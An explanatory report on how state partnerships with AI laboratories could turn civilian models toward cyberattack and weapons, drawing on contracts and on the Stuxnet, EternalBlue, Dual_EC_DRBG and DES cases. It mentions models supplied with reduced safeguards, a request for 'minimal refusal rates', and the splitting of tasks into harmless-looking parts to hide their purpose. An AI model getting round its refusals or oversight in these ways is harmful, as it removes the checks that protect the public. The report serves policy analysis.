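# Dual-use risks from state partnerships with civilian AI laboratories

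## What state partnerships with AI laboratories are and how they could lead to weapons

AI laboratories, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell these models to the public and to businesses, who use them to write, program and do research. Governments also buy them, and some test models before release, pay for adapted versions and bring the companies' engineers into government offices. These partnerships carry a dual-use risk, meaning that research intended for civilian purposes may be used for cyberattacks or weapons.

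One example is the agreement between OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the administration also calls the Department of War. OpenAI already held one of four contracts, each worth up to $200 million, that the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), announced in July 2025. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and the department extended the work to classified networks, which are government computer networks cleared for secret information. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company runs the models in the cloud behind its own safety filters, provides engineers who hold security clearances, and lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", a condition known as an "any lawful use" term. OpenAI rules out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous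 weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. These exclusions don't cover breaking into a foreign government's computers, although OpenAI adds that the department's intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement.

### Dual use and the two sides of a flaw

A technology is dual-use if it serves both civilian and military or intelligence purposes. General-purpose AI models are unusually dual-use because their makers train them for many tasks rather than for one product or mission. For example, a model that can read a long program and find where it fails is useful to both a bank's programmers and a military hacker.

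An invented example shows how close the two uses are. Suppose a hospital's booking program reserves memory for a name of 64 letters but never checks the length of what people type. A longer name spills into the neighbouring memory, where the program stores a note of which instruction to run next. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software, hardware or mathematics that an attacker could use. Once the program's maker knows of it, the maker can repair it with a line or two of code that rejects long names. An intruder who knows of it can instead write a name whose extra letters overwrite the note and make the computer run the intruder's commands. That name is an exploit, a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. As long as the maker does not know about the flaw, it is a zero-day, and no repair exists. Someone who then uses the exploit to copy or scramble the hospital's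 records is carrying out an offensive cyber operation, which means breaking into, spying on, disrupting or damaging someone else's computer systems.

Repairing a software flaw and attacking through it require the same work up to the flaw's discovery, and often some of the same work afterward, since security researchers commonly write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. A defender wants the software's maker to know about the flaw immediately, while an attacker benefits for as long as the maker doesn't know. In June 2026, a US official said that Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). Mythos found them during a red-team test, a mock attack ordered by the systems' owner. The same search of another country's networks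 would have been the first stage of an intrusion.

### Forms of partnership

The July 2025 awards were prototype contracts, which pay a company to develop and test a capability before the government makes any large purchase. The $200 million was the maximum the government could pay. Under what CDAO called a "commercial-first" approach, the department starts from products already on the market, so it builds military models from civilian ones.

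Other arrangements put finished models onto government networks. Anthropic stated in July 2025 that its Claude models already worked inside "mission workflows on classified networks" through Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces. The Pentagon also runs an unclassified portal, GenAI.mil. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini there at the end of August 2026. A model's presence on a military network is weak evidence of how much it does there, because what users can do with it varies a great deal. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the portal did not allow users to build agents, programs that let a model carry out tasks by itself. The same official said that a private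 Claude subscription at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems.

Some laboratories provide staff as well as software. An embedded engineer is a laboratory employee who works inside a government agency to adapt and run the laboratory's model. OpenAI's February 2026 terms allow such engineers to work even in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US military operations, according to contract papers described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Anthropic reportedly has about half a dozen engineers inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, to help it use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026) does not make clear what part, if any, the engineers play in live operations.

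Pre-release testing gives the state early access to a model but no right to deploy it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, does this testing. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Developers may provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The safety reason for this is sound, because testers have to get past a model's refusals to learn the worst it can do, but it also means that a government office may work with a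 more compliant version than the public ever sees.

A presidential order of June 2026 went further and asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). By mid-October, the administration had not published the framework for these reviews. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, treats the framework as effectively a licensing system and lists unknowns including which models it covers and whether a company may also share a model with other governments.

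Laboratories also tell the state about flaws they discover, which gives it knowledge but no software. In a joint statement of December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the US government and then consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

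These partnerships are likely to grow. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo of June 2026 called for deeper partnerships between national security agencies and AI companies.

### Five routes from civilian research to offensive use

Civilian AI research could reach cyberattack or weapons through these partnerships in five ways.

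1. The state uses the ordinary model. Nobody alters anything; an officer or analyst gives the model an offensive task. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", according to The Intercept.
2. The laboratory customises the model, so that it becomes better at the state's tasks. Anthropic built a set of models from the feedback of national security agencies and gave them a better grasp of cybersecurity data and of languages that matter to those agencies, as it explains in Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*.
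3. The laboratory reduces the model's refusals, the cases in which it declines to carry out a request. A Pentagon text published in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", though OpenAI and the Pentagon maintain that it was a draft and that the final contract has no such wording.
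4. Military needs steer the laboratory's research. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with all four laboratories provided for briefings on military missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies", as The Intercept found.
5. The laboratory's discoveries pass to the state. The US government knew of the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had found before the public did.

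In practice the routes overlap. Central Command may have used the public version of Claude or an adapted one; the phrase "large language model services" in The Intercept's account could describe either. Anthropic's government models are customised, and they also "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Intelligence analysts need a model that will work with classified documents, but removing those refusals does not mean the model will write an exploit.

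In the cryptography case, knowledge moved from laboratory to state, but the companies describe only a defensive use for it. They support the government's call for a faster move to newer encryption standards, which do not share the weaknesses. To use the knowledge offensively, the state would have to exploit the flaws in systems that had not yet made the move.

Steering is the only one of the five that changes what a laboratory sets out to discover. In the other cases, the research can continue as before while its products or findings go to new users. The main reassuring argument is that laboratories with large civilian markets have strong commercial reasons to keep building broadly useful systems. If that is right, steering is less likely, and heavy customisation probably is too, since engineers who work on a special military version are not working on the product that earns most of the money.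 But these commercial reasons offer no protection against a state that uses the ordinary model. A laboratory focused only on civilian customers will still try to make its model better at programming, which also makes the model more capable of carrying out cyberattacks.

### How the laboratories' own rules changed

Some laboratories once ruled out several of these routes in their own policies. Google did so after its staff protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which it had developed AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 for Google to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the next month. In June the company published AI principles in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, for other technologies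 made mainly to injure people or to help directly in injuring them, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

The pledge allowed some military work. In the same document, Google said it would keep working with governments and armed forces in other areas, listing cybersecurity first. The clause on weapons did not clearly cover a tool for stealing files from a foreign ministry, since such a tool injures nobody, though a broader clause against technologies likely to cause "overall harm" might have. Google also said it would consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or developing a custom one, a distinction close to that between using an ordinary model and customising one.

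Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" by name. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the company then rewrote the page and dropped "military and warfare". OpenAI kept a ban on using its service to harm people, and listed developing or using weapons as an example. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, said that this ban still applied to militaries and also covered "unauthorized activities that violate the security of any service or system". He said OpenAI made the change because it wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

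Critics thought the remaining ban was too narrow to have much effect. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, told The Intercept that the new text replaced safety with legality as the standard, and that much weapons development and warfare is lawful. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman objected to singling out weapons at all. Suchman argued that a weapon depends on the command systems around it, so a company that supplies those systems contributes to what the weapon does. On that view, a model's role in choosing targets matters more than whether it fires the weapon.

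Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance on February 4, 2025 (Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). Google justified the change in *Responsible AI*, arguing that AI had become a general-purpose technology as pervasive as mobile phones and that democracies should lead the worldwide competition over it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a similar case in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), adding that models were so widely available that much of the field was "commoditized". He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons and hoped that research could push cyber and biological defence ahead of attack. Google now weighs whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks" instead of applying fixed exclusions. It still considers whether a project needs custom research or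 can rely on widely available technology.

Five months later both companies had Pentagon contracts. The timing does not prove that they changed their rules to win the contracts, though OpenAI had openly wanted room for national security work. Because of the changes, refusals that once followed from a published rule now depend on a company's judgement of each project and on the terms it can negotiate.

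Several kinds of evidence can help establish whether the five routes have been used in practice. Historical cases show what states did with security flaws they kept secret, but these cases predate models that can find such flaws. Contracts record what the parties agreed to attempt, though many passages are redacted, and public disputes over terms show what each side was willing to fight for. Capability tests measure what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. Press reports come closest to describing real operations but rely on anonymous sources, while official disclosures come from parties with reasons to be selective. Studies of firms that took state contracts can detect changes in their research, but only over years, and the Pentagon's contracts with these laboratories date from 2025.

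## Historical cases of state cyber weapons

Stuxnet and EternalBlue, two of the best-documented historical cases, are programs that states built to attack computers. Stuxnet sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the NSA used EternalBlue for spying until someone stole it. Two more cases, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG and the Data Encryption Standard, are encryption standards that the NSA helped to shape. Civilian companies or research institutions took part in all four, sometimes unknowingly.

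### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Its target was almost certainly Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. The plant uses centrifuges, tall tubes that spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the part that can fuel reactors and bombs. Industrial computers called controllers, made by the German company Siemens, run the machinery. Stuxnet took over controllers of this kind and changed the speed of the motors to break the centrifuges, while showing the plant's staff recordings of normal operation.

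The best evidence about the target comes from the worm's code. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, compared the code with what their institute, a private group in Washington, knew about Iran's IR-1 centrifuge. The code gives the motor's normal speed as 1,064 cycles per second. A government official had given the institute the same figure for the IR-1 in 2008, before the worm is thought to have reached Iran. The highest speed in the code is about the speed at which the IR-1's aluminium rotor would fly apart. The worm also did harm only if it found a particular arrangement of controllers. Ralph Langner, a German security consultant who decoded much of the worm, called it "a marksman's job" in an interview with Broad, Markoff and Sanger (2011), in *Israel Tests on Worm Called Crucial in Iran Nuclear Delay*, a New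 York Times report.

How much damage Stuxnet did is less certain. Albright and colleagues inferred from international inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Broad and colleagues give the number as 984, and one part of the code appears to send commands to 984 linked machines. Iran ran its IR-1 centrifuges in groups of 164, so 984 is exactly six groups. Despite this match, Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet only "a reasonable explanation" for the losses. The IR-1 was unreliable and could fail at a rate of ten percent a year without sabotage. They also could not confirm that Natanz had the types of motor-control equipment that the worm searched for. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the months when the centrifuges failed, although it stayed far below what the machines were designed to produce.

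*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (The New York Times, 2012) reported that the attacks put nearly 1,000 of 5,000 spinning centrifuges out of action, about a fifth. The loss is closer to a ninth of the 8,692 centrifuges that Iran had installed at the peak. But the newspaper's sources placed the loss a few weeks after the worm became public in the summer of 2010, at least half a year after the breakage in the inspectors' data. Either someone misremembered the date or Iran lost two batches of similar size.

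The same sources, participants in the programme who mostly spoke anonymously, said the United States and Israel had built the worm together. They said the programme, code-named Olympic Games, began in 2006 under President Bush and that President Obama accelerated it. The NSA and a secret Israeli unit wrote the code. At the time of the report, the US government had never admitted using such a weapon.

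A criminal case gives this account some official support. General James Cartwright, who had helped present the idea to Bush, pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to the FBI about classified information he had given to two reporters. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Pleads Guilty* omits the subject of the leak, but Anchorage Daily News (2016) identifies one of the reporters as David Sanger, whose book had exposed Stuxnet. The plea makes it likely that Sanger had real classified information to work from, but it does not confirm any particular detail.

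The part of the Stuxnet story most relevant to AI laboratories is a security test. In early 2008, Siemens cooperated with the US Department of Homeland Security and Idaho National Laboratory, an Energy Department research centre, as they looked for weaknesses in a widely used Siemens controller. That July, the company and the laboratory presented a 62-page paper on the controller's vulnerabilities at a conference in Chicago. Broad and colleagues reported that the work gave the laboratory a chance to find well-hidden holes that Stuxnet exploited the following year.

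Both institutions confirmed the partnership and described it as defensive. Siemens called it part of its routine efforts to protect its products. The Idaho laboratory said that it had many such partnerships with manufacturers and that the paper did not detail specific flaws an attacker could use, but it would not comment on its classified work. The test is therefore well established, but it is an inference that its results reached the people who built Stuxnet. If Olympic Games began in 2006 and centrifuges were already spinning out of control in 2008, as The New York Times later reported, the test did not start the programme, though it could have improved later versions of Stuxnet.

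Other researchers may have contributed without knowing it. According to the 2012 report, US officials borrowed centrifuges that Libya had surrendered and ran destructive tests on them. They divided this work among several Energy Department laboratories so that even trusted nuclear staff would not guess its purpose. According to the 2011 report, however, the most important tests took place at Dimona, Israel's nuclear complex, and the American work may have played a supporting role.

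The worm spread far beyond Natanz. Albright and colleagues explain that the plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the worm needed to infect ordinary computers until somebody carried it inside on a removable drive. The security company Symantec traced 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran that the worm had attacked between June 2009 and May 2010, according to MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011), so it had been spreading outside the plant for a year. The explanation that officials gave Obama in 2010 is therefore at best incomplete. They told him that a programming error had let the worm onto an engineer's computer, which carried it out of the plant and onto the internet, and one of them suspected a change that the Israelis had made.

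By the end of September 2010, Symantec had counted more than 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, of which more than 60,000 were in Iran. Most came to little harm because they controlled no centrifuges, but each one held a copy of the weapon that others could study. "It's like a playbook," said the security researcher Ralph Langner. He feared that anyone who examined the code carefully could build something similar.

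### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, but Microsoft had no role in creating the exploit. In a 2017 Washington Post article, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, former employees said the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years. They recalled that some officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that the agency should tell Microsoft. It did not, and unnamed officials later defended the decision as necessary for gathering foreign intelligence, according to SC Magazine.

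The NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw that its EternalBlue tool exploited only when it learned that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had the tool. According to Malware News, Microsoft released a patch in March 2017 after the NSA's warning. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later, and a month after that, attackers put a modified version into WannaCry, a worm they used to encrypt people's files and demand payment to restore them.

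WannaCry spread to at least 150 countries, according to the Reuters report *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (Fortune, 2017), and infected more than 300,000 computers, according to SC Magazine. British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. Cyence, which models the cost of cyberattacks, estimated total losses of up to $4 billion, though such estimates depend on assumptions about lost business that are hard to check. The US and British governments blamed North Korea.

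NotPetya followed in June 2017. It began with a corrupted update to a Ukrainian accounting program and spread to multinational companies, including the shipping firm Maersk, which lost up to $300 million. It looked like another ransom demand, but victims had no real way to recover their files. The US and British governments attributed it to the Russian military. The commonly quoted damage figure, more than $10 billion, is a White House estimate that former official Tom Bossert confirmed to Wired in 2018.

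Not all of that harm can be attributed to the NSA. NotPetya used EternalBlue, the tool stolen from the agency, but it also collected passwords from infected computers and used them to enter others, including some that had Microsoft's patch. Nobody knows how much damage it would have done without EternalBlue. WannaCry depended on EternalBlue much more heavily, so its harm is more strongly linked to the agency's secrecy.

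Earlier disclosure would have given the owners of Windows computers years, rather than two months, to install the patch before WannaCry, but it would not have protected everyone. Updating Windows was enough to stop EternalBlue, as Axios' *NSA's rogue hacking tool sparks debate* (2019) pointed out, yet newspapers were still reporting attacks with it two years after WannaCry. One reported target was the city of Baltimore, though that report is doubtful because a Maryland congressman said that the NSA had told him the attackers did not use the tool. Some of the blame therefore belongs to organisations that did not update their computers.

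### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software needs random numbers to make its secret keys. An eavesdropper who can predict those numbers can work out the keys and read the messages, however good the rest of the system is. The NSA promoted a method for producing such numbers called Dual_EC_DRBG, and in 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian US agency, included it in an official standard.

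NIST's Dual_EC_DRBG standard for generating random numbers relied on two fixed values, with no convincing explanation of how they were chosen. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the values could have kept a secret number connecting them. Anyone with that number could predict the generator's future output after seeing a little of it. The researchers did not claim that anyone had the number. In 2013 the New York Times reported, from documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had worked to insert weaknesses into encryption standards, including this one. NIST withdrew it the next year.

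Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, states without qualification that the NSA put a backdoor (a hidden way in) into the generator, and few cryptographers would disagree. However, Shumow and Ferguson proved only that a backdoor was possible. The NSA has never admitted to the backdoor, and the case that it held the secret number rests on the leaked documents and the lack of any good alternative explanation.

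The evidence about money is weaker. In December 2013 Reuters reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the encryption company RSA Security had accepted $10 million from the NSA in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its toolkits for programmers. RSA, a leading company in its field, denied ever making a contract with the intention of weakening its products. Both accounts could be true if RSA took the money believing that the NSA's method was sound. The sum was trivial for a state but large for the people making the decision. Reuters noted that it was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year.

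Someone other than the NSA later exploited the design. In 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, found unauthorised code in its products. Outside researchers established that an intruder had replaced one of the two values in Juniper's version of the generator, presumably with one for which the intruder knew the secret. The intruder did not need to steal anything from the NSA, because the standard already contained a mechanism that could serve as a backdoor.

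### The Data Encryption Standard

The NSA's role in the Data Encryption Standard (DES) was more mixed. In the early 1970s, NIST's predecessor asked for a cipher, a method of scrambling data, that banks and government offices could use to protect unclassified information. IBM submitted one, and the NSA evaluated it. The version adopted as the national standard in 1977 had a secret key of only 56 bits, shorter than keys IBM had worked with earlier. Critics also distrusted the substitution tables that control the scrambling, because IBM and the NSA kept the reasons for their design secret.

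The tables in DES turned out to be better than the critics feared. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which attacks ciphers by studying how small changes in a message alter the encrypted result. DES resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith, one of its designers, explained in 1994 that IBM had known about the attack since 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. IBM had kept the attack secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing it would have helped other countries attack ciphers and improve their own.

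Accounts differ on how much credit the NSA deserves. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency worked closely with IBM to strengthen the tables. Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's team, insisted that his staff had developed the whole algorithm. At the least, the NSA knew about the attack and allowed a civilian standard to resist it.

According to the NSA history, the agency wanted to cut the DES key from IBM's 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so cutting eight bits made trying every key 256 times easier. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. In the 1970s only a rich organisation could have considered such a search. The resulting cipher protected American banks from clever opponents with small budgets, but a well-funded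 intelligence agency could perhaps still break it.

### The suspect seeds of the elliptic curves

After Dual_EC_DRBG, people had good reason to re-examine other standards that contained unexplained numbers, including the elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000. An elliptic curve is a type of equation that can serve as the basis for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. A fixed procedure generated part of each standard curve's equation from a long number called a seed. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the NSA supplied the seeds without explanation. The best available account was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made them from a joke sentence about giving himself and a colleague a raise, and had then forgotten the wording.

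The worry was that the NSA had tried a huge number of seeds until one produced a curve that it secretly knew how to break. In 2017, the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a scenario in which the agency could choose among about 2⁷⁰ seeds, enough to find a curve in a small, hypothetical class of weak curves.

In October 2026, Anthropic researchers used the company's Claude model to find the real source of the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had initialized from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. The seed for the widely used curve P-256, for example, came from a clock reading in the early hours of August 16, 1997. Valsorda wrote a separate program that reproduced the seeds (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026), so the result does not depend on trusting Anthropic.

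This leaves very little room for cheating. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or 2²⁶. Valsorda generously allows that the NSA could have picked any of the first 16 usable candidates after each starting time, which gives about a billion choices, or 2³⁰. That is a trillion times fewer than Bernstein and Lange's scenario requires. The allowance of 16 is meant to cover the fact that about half the seeds that pass the known tests do not appear in the standard, and nobody knows why.

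The finding does not rule out a weakness common enough to hit in a billion tries, or one that affects all curves of this type. But outside cryptographers would have had to miss such a weakness in more than 25 years of study. Valsorda now recommends the NIST curves over their main rival. The NSA's involvement and an unexplained number were grounds for suspecting both the NIST curves and Dual_EC_DRBG, but only the suspicion about Dual_EC_DRBG was correct.

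### How far the analogy with AI models holds

The comparison with AI depends heavily on who develops the technology. Government programmers wrote Stuxnet and, as far as anyone knows, EternalBlue. But a civilian company builds a general-purpose model for its own reasons, and the state later becomes a customer. DES is the closest of the four cases to this pattern, since IBM designed it as a commercial product and an intelligence agency then influenced it.

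The DES case also shows how such a partnership can affect what a company publishes. IBM found an important attack and did not disclose it for about two decades. AI laboratories have so far published some attacks and withheld the details of others. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a new attack on HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and another on a reduced version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. Neither threatened any system in use. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses that do affect cryptography in use, but withheld the details. Withholding them may well be right while repairs are under way, but it leaves the state with knowledge that the public lacks, as IBM's silence did.

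The second large difference, at least from the two attack tools, is that AI models have a civilian market. Stuxnet had no civilian buyers, but Anthropic and OpenAI can sell the same model to a hospital and to the Pentagon, which gives them a strong reason to keep the hospital satisfied. The encryption cases suggest that this protects the public only against changes that customers can notice. RSA kept its commercial customers when it adopted a bad random number generator because they could not tell good output from predictable output. Buyers of DES could see that the key was short, and some complained loudly, but it stayed at 56 bits. Customers would probably notice if military work made the ordinary AI model worse at programming, but they would have no way of noticing a separate version that refused fewer requests.

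EternalBlue was a small program that any number of people could use for free once the Shadow Brokers published it, and Stuxnet spread by copying itself. A laboratory's best AI model is less likely to leak, because it does not spread by accident and normally stays on computers that the laboratory or its cloud provider controls. The government can use the model without necessarily holding a copy. However, a leak could do more harm, because a thief could use the model to find new flaws, while the Shadow Brokers had a fixed collection of old ones. Theft is not a concern for open-weight models, because their makers publish them deliberately.

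The analogy with EternalBlue holds almost completely for exploits that a state produces with a model. These would be files much like EternalBlue, stored on government computers much like the ones it leaked from, so the laboratory's own security would not protect them.

The comparison fails most clearly on repair. Microsoft's update closed the hole that EternalBlue used, making the tool useless against any computer with the update installed. No Windows update could make a general-purpose model useless in this way. The model is more like the staff who discovered the flaw than the exploit they wrote, because it can go on to look for other flaws. Microsoft can also use a model to find flaws in its own software and fix them before attackers can use them, whereas a copy of EternalBlue could not have helped anyone find new flaws. These fixes help defenders only if people install them, and WannaCry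 struck two months after Microsoft released its update.

Nobody could recall Stuxnet in 2010, but a laboratory can alter or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Whether it could do the same to a model on a classified network depends on the technical arrangements and the contract.

Obama decided to continue the attacks on Natanz after the worm had escaped, and intelligence officials decided to keep the Windows flaw secret. Siemens and Microsoft had no say in either decision, and Siemens may not have known that there was one. AI laboratories are in a stronger position because the state needs their continuing cooperation. They can negotiate conditions, train their models to refuse some requests, and decline contracts. But conditions help only if the laboratory can see what its model is being used for. Officials divided the centrifuge tests among several laboratories to prevent the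 staff from understanding them, and an agency could likewise divide a task for a model into parts that look harmless.

The Siemens test is perhaps the most instructive precedent, although it is uncertain how its results were used. The company and a government laboratory looked for flaws together for good defensive reasons, but the government also had an offensive use for flaws. AI laboratories that test models with the state, or report to it what their models discover, are in a similar position. If Broad and colleagues are right, the company's good intentions did not determine how the state used the knowledge; otherwise, the partnership simply made Siemens controllers safer.

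### The selection of famous failures

These cases are well known largely because something went wrong. Stuxnet became public because it spread, and EternalBlue because someone stole it. Suspicions about Dual_EC_DRBG might still be obscure if Snowden had not leaked documents. These cases therefore provide very little evidence of how often state access to civilian technology leads to harm.

Harmless cooperation rarely makes the news. The Idaho laboratory described the Siemens project as one of many with manufacturers, and no comparable story has emerged about the others. Disclosure of flaws also gets little attention. The security writer Schneier, in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, cites a statement by the NSA's then director, Michael Rogers, that the US government reports 91 percent of the vulnerabilities it discovers to the companies concerned. By that measure, EternalBlue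 belonged to a small minority. However, the figure comes from an interested party and counts trivial and disastrous flaws equally. If the government keeps the most useful flaws, the remaining nine percent could account for most of the risk.

Successful secrecy biases the list in the opposite direction by keeping some cases off it. In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described Fast16, a sabotage program from 2005 that secretly altered the results of high-precision engineering software. Paganini (2026), in *Fast16*, reports evidence that the United States may have developed it. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, judges it almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and used against Iran years before Stuxnet. Traces of it had been in the Shadow Brokers' published files since 2017, but researchers took another nine years to explain publicly what it did. Other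 tools from the same period may never have leaked.

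## What the contract documents say

Some of the paperwork behind the Pentagon's work with AI laboratories became public after 14 months, much sooner than Fast16 did. In September 2026 The Intercept described more than 400 pages that it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to US government records unless an exemption applies. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the lawsuit, has posted the documents online. They cover the 2025 prototype contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and several later amendments. The government blacked out much of the text.

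It matters whether a contract clause requires a laboratory to do something or only allows it, because the laboratory can refuse in the second case.

### Legal form and money

The lawsuit was necessary partly because of the kind of contract the Pentagon chose. The OpenAI and Anthropic awards, at least, are "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the government's ordinary purchasing rules. Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that such agreements do not appear on USASpending.gov, a public website that tracks federal spending. Anyone could once look them up in another database, but in February 2026 the government began redirecting that database's visitors to a site that requires an account.

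The sums in these records are much smaller than the headline figures. OpenAI's contract began in June 2025, a month before the joint announcement. By the end of March 2026, the Pentagon had committed $1,999,999 to it, one percent of the $200 million ceiling, according to HigherGov, a company that republishes federal procurement records. An amendment had added a year to the contract and one dollar to its value. That amount is unlikely to change the research plans of a company of OpenAI's size, but the prospect of the other $198 million might, as might the larger purchases that can follow a successful prototype.

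In October 2025, US Cyber Command, the military headquarters for operations in computer networks, awarded OpenAI $3.5 million over one year for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov. The phrase probably means teaching the command's staff to use OpenAI's products, though it could conceivably mean training a model. Either way, a command that carries out offensive cyber operations was paying a civilian laboratory for help. The record does not show how the staff used any training they received.

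### Duties and permissions in the 2025 contracts

All four laboratories agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses from logistics to "warfighting". OpenAI had described its contract to the public in milder terms, mentioning health care for service members and their families, purchasing data, and "proactive cyber defense", and had stated that every use must comply with OpenAI's policies. The two descriptions are compatible because the contract's purpose is broad enough to cover both a hospital appointment system and a tool for planning airstrikes, though it does not by itself oblige a laboratory to build the airstrike tool.

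Most of the laboratories' duties come from an information-sharing clause in all four contracts. They must give the Pentagon access to their best language models and advise it on how to adopt them. They must also brief officials on how well the models perform and how the laboratories expect the technology to develop. Google also agreed to tell the Pentagon how adversaries use AI. Staff from all four companies were to join tabletop exercises, in which participants play through an imagined crisis. These duties give the state knowledge about models and their uses, but nothing in The Intercept's account of the clause suggests that the laboratories had to hand over particular vulnerabilities.

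The contracts also permit, but do not require, sharing sensitive material with the laboratories. This may include the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, benchmark datasets for military uses, and briefings on missions and threats that are meant to inform what the laboratories develop and release.

A briefing could steer research without anyone ordering a weapon. Suppose, as an invented example, that officers tell a laboratory how long their analysts need to work out the layout of a foreign computer network from scraps of intercepted traffic. The laboratory could build a separate tool for the Pentagon. It could also add more problems of this kind to the training of its next general-purpose model, which would make that model more useful to both civilian network engineers and anyone planning an intrusion. An outsider comparing the new model with the old one could not tell that a military briefing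 had prompted the change.

Briefings can also make a laboratory more careful. An official who explains how a hostile state might use a model could persuade the laboratory to delay the model's release or strengthen its safeguards.

The benchmark datasets may matter more than the briefings. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers use to score a model. The Pentagon has an ordinary reason to supply some, since it needs to know whether a model works on its problems before it pays for more. But developers also use scores to decide which version of a model to keep. A laboratory that regularly tested its models on military tasks would have a military score to improve, alongside its scores for programming and mathematics. Secrecy limits this somewhat, because a laboratory could hardly train its public model on classified examples that the model might repeat to customers. Its cleared staff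 could still look at the scores, though. There is no public information on whether any laboratory received such a dataset.

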